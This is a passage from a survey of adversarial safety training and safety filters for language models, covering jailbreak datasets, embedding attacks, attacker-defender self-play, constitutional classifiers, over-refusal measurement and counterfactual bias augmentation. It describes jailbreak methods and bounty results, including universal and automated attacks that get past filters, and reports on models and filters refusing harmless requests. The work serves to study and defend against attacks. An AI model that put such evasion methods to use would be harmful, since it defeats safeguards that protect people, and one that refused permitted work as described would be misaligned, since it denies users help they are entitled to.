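Learning to refuse plain requests gave little protection against disguised ones, and learning to refuse disguised requests gave only partial protection against plain ones. One objection to this approach is that a model may only learn to recognise the kinds of attack it has seen. After safety training, attacks from another collection (last column) succeeded about eight times as often as attacks from the generator that had supplied the training data. But they succeeded 66% of the time without any safety data, so most of the protection carried over.

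Adding only 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 ordinary ones made a large difference, but getting more than 95% of responses right took up to 60,000 safety examples.

### Attacking the numbers behind the words

The attacks in WildJailbreak stay the same while the model changes. Adversarial training in the strict sense computes a new attack for every update. This is slow for text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed slightly, so the attacker has to search through combinations of words. One early method needed 2,570 passes through the model to compute a single attack.

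*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) avoided this search. A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack changes those numbers in small steps, as an attack on a picture changes pixels. This took 20 passes instead of 2,570, and one training update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568. The altered numbers no longer correspond to any readable text, but the trained models still became much more resistant to several attacks that use real text.

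The attack is designed to make one particular harmful response more likely, whereas an attack on an image classifier is usually designed to make the correct label less likely. Training then lowers the probability of the harmful response and raises the probability of a refusal.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues combine generated prompts with attacks on embeddings in a method they call Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT). Ideally, a trainer would minimise the worst-case loss near every prompt that might draw out a harmful response, weighted by how likely each prompt is. Actual training can fall short of this in two ways:

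- **Coverage.** The training prompts leave out part of the distribution, such as requests in the past tense.
- **Worst case.** The search near a given prompt misses the change that would do the most damage.

Attacks on the embeddings of a fixed dataset reduce the second error but do little about the first. Hu and colleagues connect the two errors with two kinds of attack prompt. Some prompts exploit the quirks of one model and usually fail on other models. Other prompts are text that would naturally come before a harmful response, and tend to work on many models because the models learned from similar data.

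To cover the natural prompts, the trainer needs to start from a harmful response and sample prompts that could have led to it. An ordinary language model predicts the response from the prompt, but a diffusion language model learns the probability of prompt and response together, so it can hold the response fixed and fill in the prompt. Hu and colleagues took harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing models, and had a diffusion model called LLaDA write 1,000 prompts for each. They tried every prompt on the model they wanted to protect and kept the 16 for each behaviour that drew out the most harmful replies, 1,600 prompts in total.

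The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y,\,r)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ord}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y,\,r)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)$$

The first expectation is over a harmful response *y* drawn from the dataset and then a prompt *x* drawn from the diffusion model. This term is meant to reduce the coverage error, and the 2*M*ε bound applies to it.

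The maximum represents the attack, which changes the embeddings by δ. The attack runs for 20 steps on Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. The size of δ is effectively unlimited, unlike changes to pictures, which are limited to 8/255, so only the number of steps restrains the attack.

The loss *L*_adv compares the harmful response *y* with a refusal *r*. The loss is log 10, or about 2.3, if the harmful response is ten times as likely as the refusal, and about −2.3 if the refusal is ten times as likely. Minimising the loss shifts probability from the harmful response to the refusal. In practice, the two parts of the loss can have different weights.

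The last term protects the model's usefulness. It compares the model's output with that of the original model θ₀ on prompts from ordinary conversations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when every possible reply has the same probability under both models, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful behaviours with five types of attack. Most attacks had about a thousand tries per behaviour, and one success was enough to count the behaviour as broken. The results for Llama3-8B include MixAT, an earlier method that trains models against attacks on both text and embeddings.

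| Training | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Random alterations | Repeating the plain request | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these defences | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
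| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

At least one attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours after DAT and on 77% after MixAT, the best earlier method. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model from Alibaba, the figures were 18% and 75%.

Almost all of this lead comes from prompts that the attacker generated with a diffusion model, in the same way as DAT's training prompts. The other four attacks together broke at most 10% of behaviours for MixAT (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) and at least 8% for DAT, so DAT has no clear advantage there. Hu and colleagues can reply that the diffusion prompts expose a real weakness, because they also worked on models they weren't written for, including defended ones. But the paper's own examples of natural gaps are requests in the past tense or in another language, and neither is among the five attacks, so it is still unclear whether DAT closes those gaps.

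The comparison supports the division into two errors. Training on generated prompts without embedding attacks left the model vulnerable to random alterations (88%), while training with embedding attacks alone left it vulnerable to the diffusion prompts (88%). Combining the two methods protected it reasonably well against both.

Two further experiments varied the generated data and measured how often the diffusion prompts succeeded. In the first, using 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of one reduced the success rate from 54% to 22%. The models in this experiment answered only about 40% of harmless test requests, which may be why 16 prompts did better here than in the main comparison, where the rate was 32%. The second experiment compared the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts with the 16 least effective. The least effective ones left the success rate at 61%, worse than a single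 effective prompt. The benefit therefore depends on choosing prompts that draw out harmful responses, and using more prompts doesn't make up for choosing ineffective ones.

DAT considerably increases over-refusal. XSTest measures this with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Llama3-8B's compliance on it fell from 0.66 to 0.46, about the same as with embedding attacks alone or MixAT (both 0.46). Scores on general knowledge hardly changed. A larger λ can restore much of the compliance, but when compliance is close to its original level, DAT is only about as robust as the earlier methods. For Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 0.75 to 0.46, compared with 0.54 for embedding attacks alone and 0.39 for MixAT.

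### Recombining known skills

Coverage would be easier to achieve if new attacks were mostly made of old parts. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, examined this idea with 32 papers on attacks from a period of two years. An automated procedure extracted the skills behind each attack and compressed them into a dictionary. It then tried to describe attacks left out of the dictionary as combinations of a few entries:

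$$a\approx \sum_k c_k s_k,\qquad \text{with most } c_k=0$$

Here *a* represents an attack, each *s_k* is a skill, and *c_k* is how much of that skill the attack uses. These descriptions worked well for unseen attacks and improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills.

The researchers then trained models on many combinations of skills instead of on individual published attacks. They report substantially better resistance to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several messages, with little over-refusal. Covering more skills gave a benefit that adding more data alone did not. WildJailbreak had already combined tactics at random, but it took them from chat logs and did not test whether the same tactics could account for later attacks.

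Being able to describe an attack well after it is published does not guarantee protection against it beforehand. Some attacks exploit abilities that earlier models lacked. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives the example of attacks that use very long prompts, which became possible only when models could read prompts of that length. A dictionary compiled before then might have had no suitable entry. Recombination probably covers variations on existing methods better than it covers attacks that new capabilities make possible.

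### Data from competitions

Another way to get varied attacks is to have several teams compete to write them. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai et al., 2026) describes a competition that Amazon ran with ten university teams. Five teams built automated attackers that tried to get insecure code or help with cyberattacks, and five defended an eight-billion-parameter coding model. Each attacker had 200 conversations with each defender in each of four tournaments, which produced 19,683 usable conversations.

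The organisers designed the scoring to discourage shortcuts. They multiplied an attacker's success rate by a measure of how much its successful attacks differed in wording, and a defender's success rate by the fourth power of its usefulness. A defender that kept 90% of the original model's usefulness therefore lost about a third of its score (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A program checked the code for vulnerabilities. If it found none, three security experts voted on whether the defender had helped with something malicious. The organisers report that all three experts agreed on 73% of conversations, so some of the labels are doubtful.

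Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model, Mistral-7B, on the conversations in which the defender behaved safely. The share of secure code rose from 72.6% to 86.0% on an existing benchmark, and refusals of requests for help with cyberattacks rose from 57.1% to 73.9% on another. The paper describes these gains as 18.47% and 29.42%, which are relative increases. The benchmarks did not come from the competition, so the model had learned more than how to answer five particular attackers. However, they consist of fixed prompts, so they do not show how the model would do against a new attacker, and they do not measure over-refusal.

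The tournaments gave some support to the objection about known attacks. Attackers that did well in one round often dropped in the rankings later. Goyal and colleagues partly attributed this to defenders learning to block attacks they had already seen.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

Self-play automates the contest between attacker and defender. An attacker model rewrites a request, a defender model replies and a judge model scores the exchange. The attacker and defender then learn by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The attacks change as the defender improves, so the attacker keeps producing data aimed at the defender's current weaknesses.

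Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both roles. They write the game as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where π_A is the attacker's strategy, π_D is the defender's and *r* is the judge's score, which is at least 0 for a safe reply and negative for an unsafe one. They prove that the defender is safe against every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The argument is short. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0, so its average score at equilibrium cannot be below 0. If some prompt led to an unsafe reply, the attacker could send only that prompt and push the average below 0. It would then gain by changing its strategy,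 which contradicts the equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the judge is correct and that the attacker can choose any prompt. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, so experiments are needed to measure how close training gets to the equilibrium the theorem describes.

Later work uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out that training a single model for opposite goals updates its parameters in conflicting directions. They train the two models in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, drop the rule that one side's loss is the other's gain. Under that rule, an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker wins only if the defender answers a harmful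 request or refuses a harmless one.

Paulus and colleagues also tested how much training the attacker helps. When the attacker learned only the output format, 16.6% of WildJailbreak's test attacks succeeded against the defender, compared with 8.5% when the attacker trained too. On HarmBench's attacks the difference was small, at 5.1% and 4.7%. The judging method mattered more. When the judge scored replies one at a time instead of comparing two, attack success rose to 30.8% on WildJailbreak and 14.1% on HarmBench. Some of the benefit that people attribute to an evolving attacker may therefore come from better feedback to the defender.

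*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix two typical problems of self-play together. The attacker may settle on a few tricks that work, and the defender may forget how to resist old attacks once they stop appearing. The first problem was severe with Wen and colleagues' method. After 300 training steps, its attacker succeeded 14% of the time on average against four other models, compared with 33% for an untrained attacker.

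To keep the attacks varied, Yu and colleagues divide them into 120 types, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and ten styles. The attacker earns a bonus for an attack that makes the collection more evenly spread across the types, and the full bonus for an attack of the rarest type. Their attacker succeeded 68% of the time against the same four models.

To prevent forgetting, the program stores successful attacks and mixes some of them into later training. It estimates how dangerous a stored attack still is from *s* past successes and *f* failures:

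$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new attack has one success and no failures, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. Old evidence counts for less each round because the defender has changed since then. The default setting reduces both counts by 10% a round, so one refusal in the next round lowers the estimate to (1 + 0.9)/(2 + 0.9 + 1), or about 0.49. The program deletes an attack only when its estimate is below 0.45 and there is enough evidence, so a single lucky refusal does not remove a new attack.

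The increase in over-refusal varies between these studies. On harmless prompts that look like attacks, compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9% for Paulus and colleagues' version of Llama3.1-8B, but by less than six percentage points for their Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues report a drop from 99.2% to 96.0% for the same Llama model. The two teams used different judges, so the difference between their results is only approximate.

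### Attacks that training did not include

The objection that such training covers only known attacks is strongest for fixed datasets. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks soon resisted nearly all of them but did less well on new ones. They compared it with a model trained by self-play, in which the attacker evolves during training, and mixed ordinary conversations into the training of both. WildJailbreak's test attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed data and 37.2% after self-play. Self-play had no such advantage on a collection of human-written attacks, where the success rates were 10.4% with fixed data and 10.6% with self-play.

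Yu and colleagues collected results for three of the self-play methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using attack programs not used in training. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training | Gradient search | Rewriting by another model | Strongest single-message attack | Attack over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.9% | 44.4% | 75.0% | 94.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 22.5% | 31.9% | 66.9% | 89.9% |
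| Wen and colleagues | 11.3% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 85.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | 10.3% | 17.8% | 42.8% | 79.1% |

Every method reduced every kind of attack, so the objection is too strong if it means that training on one kind gives no protection against others. But the protection weakens as attacks differ more from the training data. The attackers in all three methods rewrite single messages. Against the best defender, attacks that unfold over a conversation still succeed at least once in ten attempts on about four out of five harmful requests, although the success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% to 37.5%.

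Paulus and colleagues saw a similar limit with unreadable attacks, which their attacker never writes. Their training reduced the success rate of a rewriting attack on Qwen2.5-7B from 45.0% to 7.2%, but a gradient search that produces meaningless strings still succeeded 25.3% of the time. The same search succeeded slightly less often against Liu and colleagues' model, at 23.4%.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) suggests that a defence may not need attack data. It protects a model by selecting and rescaling some of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding two families of attack to the training data gave 96.58%, and over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. In WildJailbreak, by contrast, a model trained only on plain requests still failed on 57.5% of disguised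 ones. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Perhaps a model that already recognises a disguised request as harmful needs only a small adjustment to refuse it, while a model without much safety training has to learn the disguises too.

Tests with fixed prompts can also make a defence look better than it is. Paulus and colleagues' Qwen model gave harmful replies to 4.7% of HarmBench's prepared attacks, but attacks computed against that model succeeded between 7.2% and 25.3% of the time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who knew how a defence worked could get past most existing safeguards. Self-play trains a model against an attacker that adapts, but a real attacker can study the finished model for as long as they like, and the model no longer learns from their attempts.

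## Safety filters trained on generated examples

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and add a filter, a separate classifier that reads the user's prompts and the model's answers and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes such a filter. The team had first tried fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, but the protection did not carry over well, for example from ordinary text to code.

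The main concern was the universal jailbreak, an attack method that works on most questions in a dangerous field. A person without expertise would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions in a row to make a chemical weapon, so a method that works consistently matters more than one lucky answer.

### From written rules to a classifier

1. **Write the rules.** The "constitution" is a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. The published example forbids topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and allows the chemistry of cooking or of fireworks. It also allows everything outside chemistry, even help with a fake ID, because this filter is only meant to stop chemical weapons.
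2. **Generate prompts and answers.** A model without any training to refuse writes prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes refusals that slipped in.
3. **Widen the coverage.** The pipeline rewords the examples, translates them and recasts them in the style of known attacks, sometimes in combination. The meaning should stay the same, and so should the label.
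4. **Add ordinary prompts.** Contractors supply a fixed pool of harmless ones.
5. **Train two classifiers.** One reads the prompt and the other reads the answer while the model is still writing it.
6. **Set the thresholds.** The team picks the scores above which the filter blocks, so that it catches as many test attacks as possible while false alarms on harmless prompts stay below fixed limits.

The second classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. For an answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t_T*, and a label *y* that is 1 if the whole answer is harmful, the training loss is

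$$L=\lambda\,L_{\text{text}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{k=1}^{T}L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

*L*_BCE (binary cross-entropy) grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label, so the classifier learns to predict after every token how the answer will turn out. The first term keeps the classifier good at predicting text, which steadies the training. During training, *p* gradually changes from the score at the current token to the highest score so far. This matches how the filter works in use, since it cannot undo stopping an answer. In a test with 10,000 answers to attacks, there were 117 cases where the filter let harmful information through before stopping.

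### Tests of the first system

Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The programmer Simon Willison objected to this goal because an attack that works on only some of the questions also exposes a gap. The most successful participant did get fully detailed answers to six questions across all attempts. The prototype was also unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

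The next version used smaller classifiers and many more rules describing harmless content. Anthropic's web announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 10,000 generated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the filter. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

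The 86% figure depends heavily on which attacks were used. On a sample of prompts from the human testers, a safety-trained model without a filter gave harmful answers only 14% of the time. The prompt classifier lowered this to 2%, and both classifiers together lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because testers had reworded many questions until they were nearly harmless.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic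 grader told them when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week, whereas a company watching real traffic could investigate suspicious users and retrain the filter.

### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made two main changes. A single "exchange" classifier now reads the answer together with its prompt, since an answer can be hard to judge without the question. A much cheaper check also runs first. This is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the chat model computes internally while it writes. The probe reads all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

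$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The idea of screening first with a check that needs little computation goes back to 2001 work on object detection, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. It suits a safety filter because a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not itself cause a refusal. The training data still come from written rules and a generator.

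Human testers attacked four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it gets more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
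| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final design adds about 1% to the model's compute, down from 23.7%. It also reports 87% fewer refusals, but this compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%. The team's newer version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is closer to a third.

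The gain in security is less certain. At the first design's rate, testers making 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none by chance. The four designs also guarded different models. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the third, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

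In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also worked against a filter from OpenAI. This weakens the evidence from human testing, because hours of human effort are a poor measure of security once a program can search for attacks. Still, filters seem to have made attacks harder. According to the British technology news site UKTN (2025), the institute could get around every system it tested, but finding a universal jailbreak had gone from taking minutes to taking several hours.

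Government testers in the US and Britain had also found weaknesses in early versions of Anthropic's filters. In response, Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and redesigned part of the system. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that outside testers found no critical jailbreak of the cybersecurity filters for Anthropic's later model, Fable 5.1.

### Why harmless examples matter

A filter that has seen only attacks and everyday chat can learn to block a whole topic. Suppose a filter should block help with burglary, and its training data consist of two prompts: "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key while she's away?" (harmful, target score 1) and "When should I prune my roses?" (harmless, target score 0). Let *t* be 1 if a prompt is about getting into a house without a key, and *h* be 1 if the house belongs to someone who hasn't agreed. The filter's score is

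$$s=w_t\,t+w_h\,h$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit both prompts perfectly. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally until each reaches 0.5. A generator then adds a harmless look-alike: "How do I get into my house without a key? I've locked myself out." Its target is 0, so a perfect fit now requires *w_t* to be 0 and therefore *w_h* to be 1.

| Prompt | *t* | *h* | Score before | Score after |
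|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's house | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The roses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked out | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A thousand more prompts about roses would not have changed the weights.

Look-alikes also improve security. With the old weights, a developer who wants few false alarms has to set the threshold above 0.5, which lets through any disguised attack that scores below the threshold. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the data from their harmless rules, keeping the pool of ordinary prompts in both cases, and found that the data improved robustness by over 40%. Removing just one kind of this data also made the classifiers worse, whether it was harmless chemistry, harmful requests outside chemistry, or harmless requests outside chemistry.

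The harmless look-alikes have to be difficult to tell apart from harmful prompts. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Models almost never refuse harmless prompts with openly protective wording, such as a request to explain security measures, so these are of little use for measuring over-refusal. The researchers therefore asked for ambiguous or educational prompts that shared sensitive words with their harmful counterparts, and models refused about 18–20% of those.

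A few well-chosen examples can replace many ordinary ones when developers train the chat model itself. A model can learn to associate refusal with harmless phrases that appear in harmful training prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers extracted these phrases and turned them into 248 harmless examples. Models trained on them refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on about 22,000 general examples, and balanced safety and usefulness better.

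WildJailbreak's harmless prompts serve a similar purpose for attack styles such as role-play or hypothetical framing. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter model refused these prompts in 17.5% of tries. The researchers sampled four replies to each prompt and kept the prompt if at least one reply was not a refusal, using that reply as the training target. This kept 91% of the prompts. If every prompt had been equally likely to be refused, 99.9% would have been kept (1 − 0.175⁴), so the model must have been refusing certain prompts nearly every time. The discarded 9% account for about half of all refusals and are the prompts on which the model most needed correcting.

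### Measuring over-refusal

The two most common tests are XSTest, which has 250 handwritten harmless prompts, and OR-Bench, whose prompts cover ten sensitive categories. Results depend on how researchers count refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a model sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) searches replies for typical refusal words, so it can count an evasive reply without them as an answer, and its scores are not comparable with those from the first method.

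An average over ordinary traffic can also hide larger effects on some users. The filter that added 0.38 points overall blocked 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. At equal robustness, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

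### How easy the rules are to change

Sharma and colleagues argue that written rules make a filter quick to adapt, since a developer can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting any by hand. They used the same method with two different sets of rules but did not measure how long it takes to adapt a filter.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a better test. Anthropic blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent blocked requests to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* found that "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the question worked normally soon afterwards. Anthropic said at launch that its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That upper limit is far above 0.05%, although the two figures count different things and the Fable filters had a much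 broader scope.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff repaired the classifier over several weeks. They rewrote the rules to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Biology-related switches fell by about 85%. The method therefore allows a large correction within weeks, but most of the work was probably deciding where to draw the line and testing the result, and generating data doesn't remove the need for either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users had harmless requests blocked throughout the tuning period, some in the middle of a task.

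A filter can block fewer requests without becoming more accurate. Anthropic deliberately blocks a margin of requests that are very likely harmless, and narrowing that margin alone reduces the number of blocks. It published no attack success rates from before and after the biology update. Similarly, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters trigger about 60% less often per session, partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. By contrast, when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, the filter flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

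### When the generator misjudges the boundary

In this method, an example's label comes from the rule the generator was following, and nobody reads most of the examples. If the generator writes a dangerous prompt for an allowed category, the filter learns to let such prompts through. The generator can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it had labelled the locked-out owner's question harmful, the weights in the burglary example would have been *w_t* = 1 and *w_h* = 0, and the filter would block anyone who had lost a key, regardless of whose house it was.

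Sharma and colleagues left data from an attack-generating program out of their second system's training set, because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisy. They advise keeping harmless examples away from the boundary. But a filter learns little from examples far from the boundary, so a developer needs prompts that are close to it and reliably harmless.

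One remedy is to have other models check the generator's work. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates 18 types of harmless prompts that look dangerous, including words with two meanings, satire and historical discussion. The classifier WildGuard removes any that it judges harmful. A second check keeps only prompts that the model in training has answered with a verified helpful reply. The first check fails when WildGuard makes the same mistake as the generator. The second, like the four-reply test on WildJailbreak's prompts, can discard harmless requests because the model wrongly refuses them.

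The model from which a classifier is trained can also introduce errors. Sharma and colleagues got better results from a model fresh from pretraining than from one already trained to be harmless, probably because the harmlessness training used a broader definition of harm that conflicted with the written rules. A generator that misplaces the boundary between harmful and harmless content is harder to replace, since the filter learns that boundary only from the generator's examples. In specialised fields such as graduate chemistry, the most direct safeguard is therefore to have experts review the rules and the examples near the boundary.

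## Counterfactual text for reducing social bias

Data for reducing social bias usually consist of counterfactual pairs, in which an attribute such as gender changes but the correct answer stays the same. Harmless look-alikes, by contrast, resemble harmful prompts but have a different label. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which Lu and colleagues named and defined in 2018, adds the missing half of each counterfactual pair to the training data.

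### How the added twin removes a link

Let *c* be a rule that changes the attribute in a text, for instance by replacing every "he" with "she" and the reverse. CDA turns a dataset *D* of texts *x* with correct answers *y* into

$$D\cup\{(c(x),\,y) : (x,y)\in D\}$$

The twin *c*(*x*) has the same answer *y* as the original text *x*. Training text for a language model has no separate answer, so the model learns to predict the words of both versions.

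If a small corpus contains 200 sentences such as "He works as an engineer", counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a gender-swapped copy of each one, such as "She works as an engineer".

| | "He", before | "She", before | "He", after | "She", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Nurse | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of engineers | 89% | 18% | 50% | 50% |

A model that fits the original corpus will continue "He works as" with "an engineer" 89% of the time, but it will continue "She works as" that way only 18% of the time. After augmentation, each pronoun appears with an occupation as often as both pronouns together did before, which for engineers is 80 + 20 = 100 times. Because the two counts are equal for every occupation, the pronoun no longer helps to predict the next words.

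This holds only for the words that the rule swaps, and only in the augmented data. A model that has already learned the link from a larger corpus may keep some of it. CDA changes only the wording, whereas counterfactual fairness also lets everything that depends on the attribute change.

Lu and colleagues measured bias as the difference between the scores a model gives to "he" and "she" for the same occupation, averaged over many occupations. In a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, CDA reduced this difference from 3.00 to 1.03, and accuracy stayed about the same. In a small language model, a version of CDA that skipped people with proper names, such as Queen Elizabeth, cut bias by 46%, while a cruder version that swapped every listed word cut it by 85%. The cruder version leaves fewer sentences without a swapped copy, and the bias test uses the same kind of swap.

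Without CDA, bias grew during training as the loss fell. We would expect this from the table, since the pronoun helps to predict the occupation.

Counterfactual twins can also help when training makes rare combinations harder to learn. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) found that this increased gender bias in a small language model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the toxicity of its text differed by 0.016 between prompts about women and prompts about men. With differential privacy, the gap was between 0.052 and 0.087. They attribute the increase to the noise obscuring non-stereotypical sentences, which are rare. Counterfactual data augmentation adds more of these sentences, and it reduced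 the extra bias.

### Edits that change the correct answer

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for another kind of training data. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people edit a text as little as possible so that its correct label changed. One task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. If the first describes two children eating pizza, "The two children are eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the second sentence contradict the first.

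A little arithmetic shows how the two methods differ. Write a feature of the text as *x* and the label as *y*, each either +1 or −1. The average of their product over a pair shows whether they go together:

$$\text{CDA: }\ \tfrac12\big[xy+(-x)y\big]=0\qquad\quad \text{label-changing edit: }\ \tfrac12\big[xy+x(-y)\big]=0$$

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) removes only the link between the swapped attribute and the label. A label-changing pair removes the link between the label and every feature the editor left unchanged, including features that are useful for the task.

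Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that such data often failed to help on new datasets partly because the edits were too narrow. A model that has seen only edits to verbs learns to rely only on verbs, so it misses the contradiction when "two children" becomes "three children". Joshi and He also proved for a simple linear model that adding counterfactual data can increase error if the edits cover too little of the useful information.

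Their experiments supported this. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on 1,400 examples in which the editors had only inserted words. It was 79% accurate on new insertions, but only 55% accurate on edits that added or removed a negation. The same model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples was 69% accurate on the negation edits. When trained on all kinds of edits, it was 70.0% accurate on a different dataset, compared with 73.8% when trained on ordinary data. Greater variety helped even when the number of examples stayed the same, so the main problem was probably that people kept making the same few kinds of edit.

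The edits also strengthened an existing bias in the original data, where sentences with "not" were more often contradictions. On sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

### Where word swapping fails

CDA with a word list depends on the swap changing only gender, which is difficult even in English. "Her" becomes "him" in one sentence and "his" in another, so the program has to identify the word's grammatical role. The list Lu and colleagues used also pairs "governor" with "matron", a swap that would change a politician's job as well as their gender.

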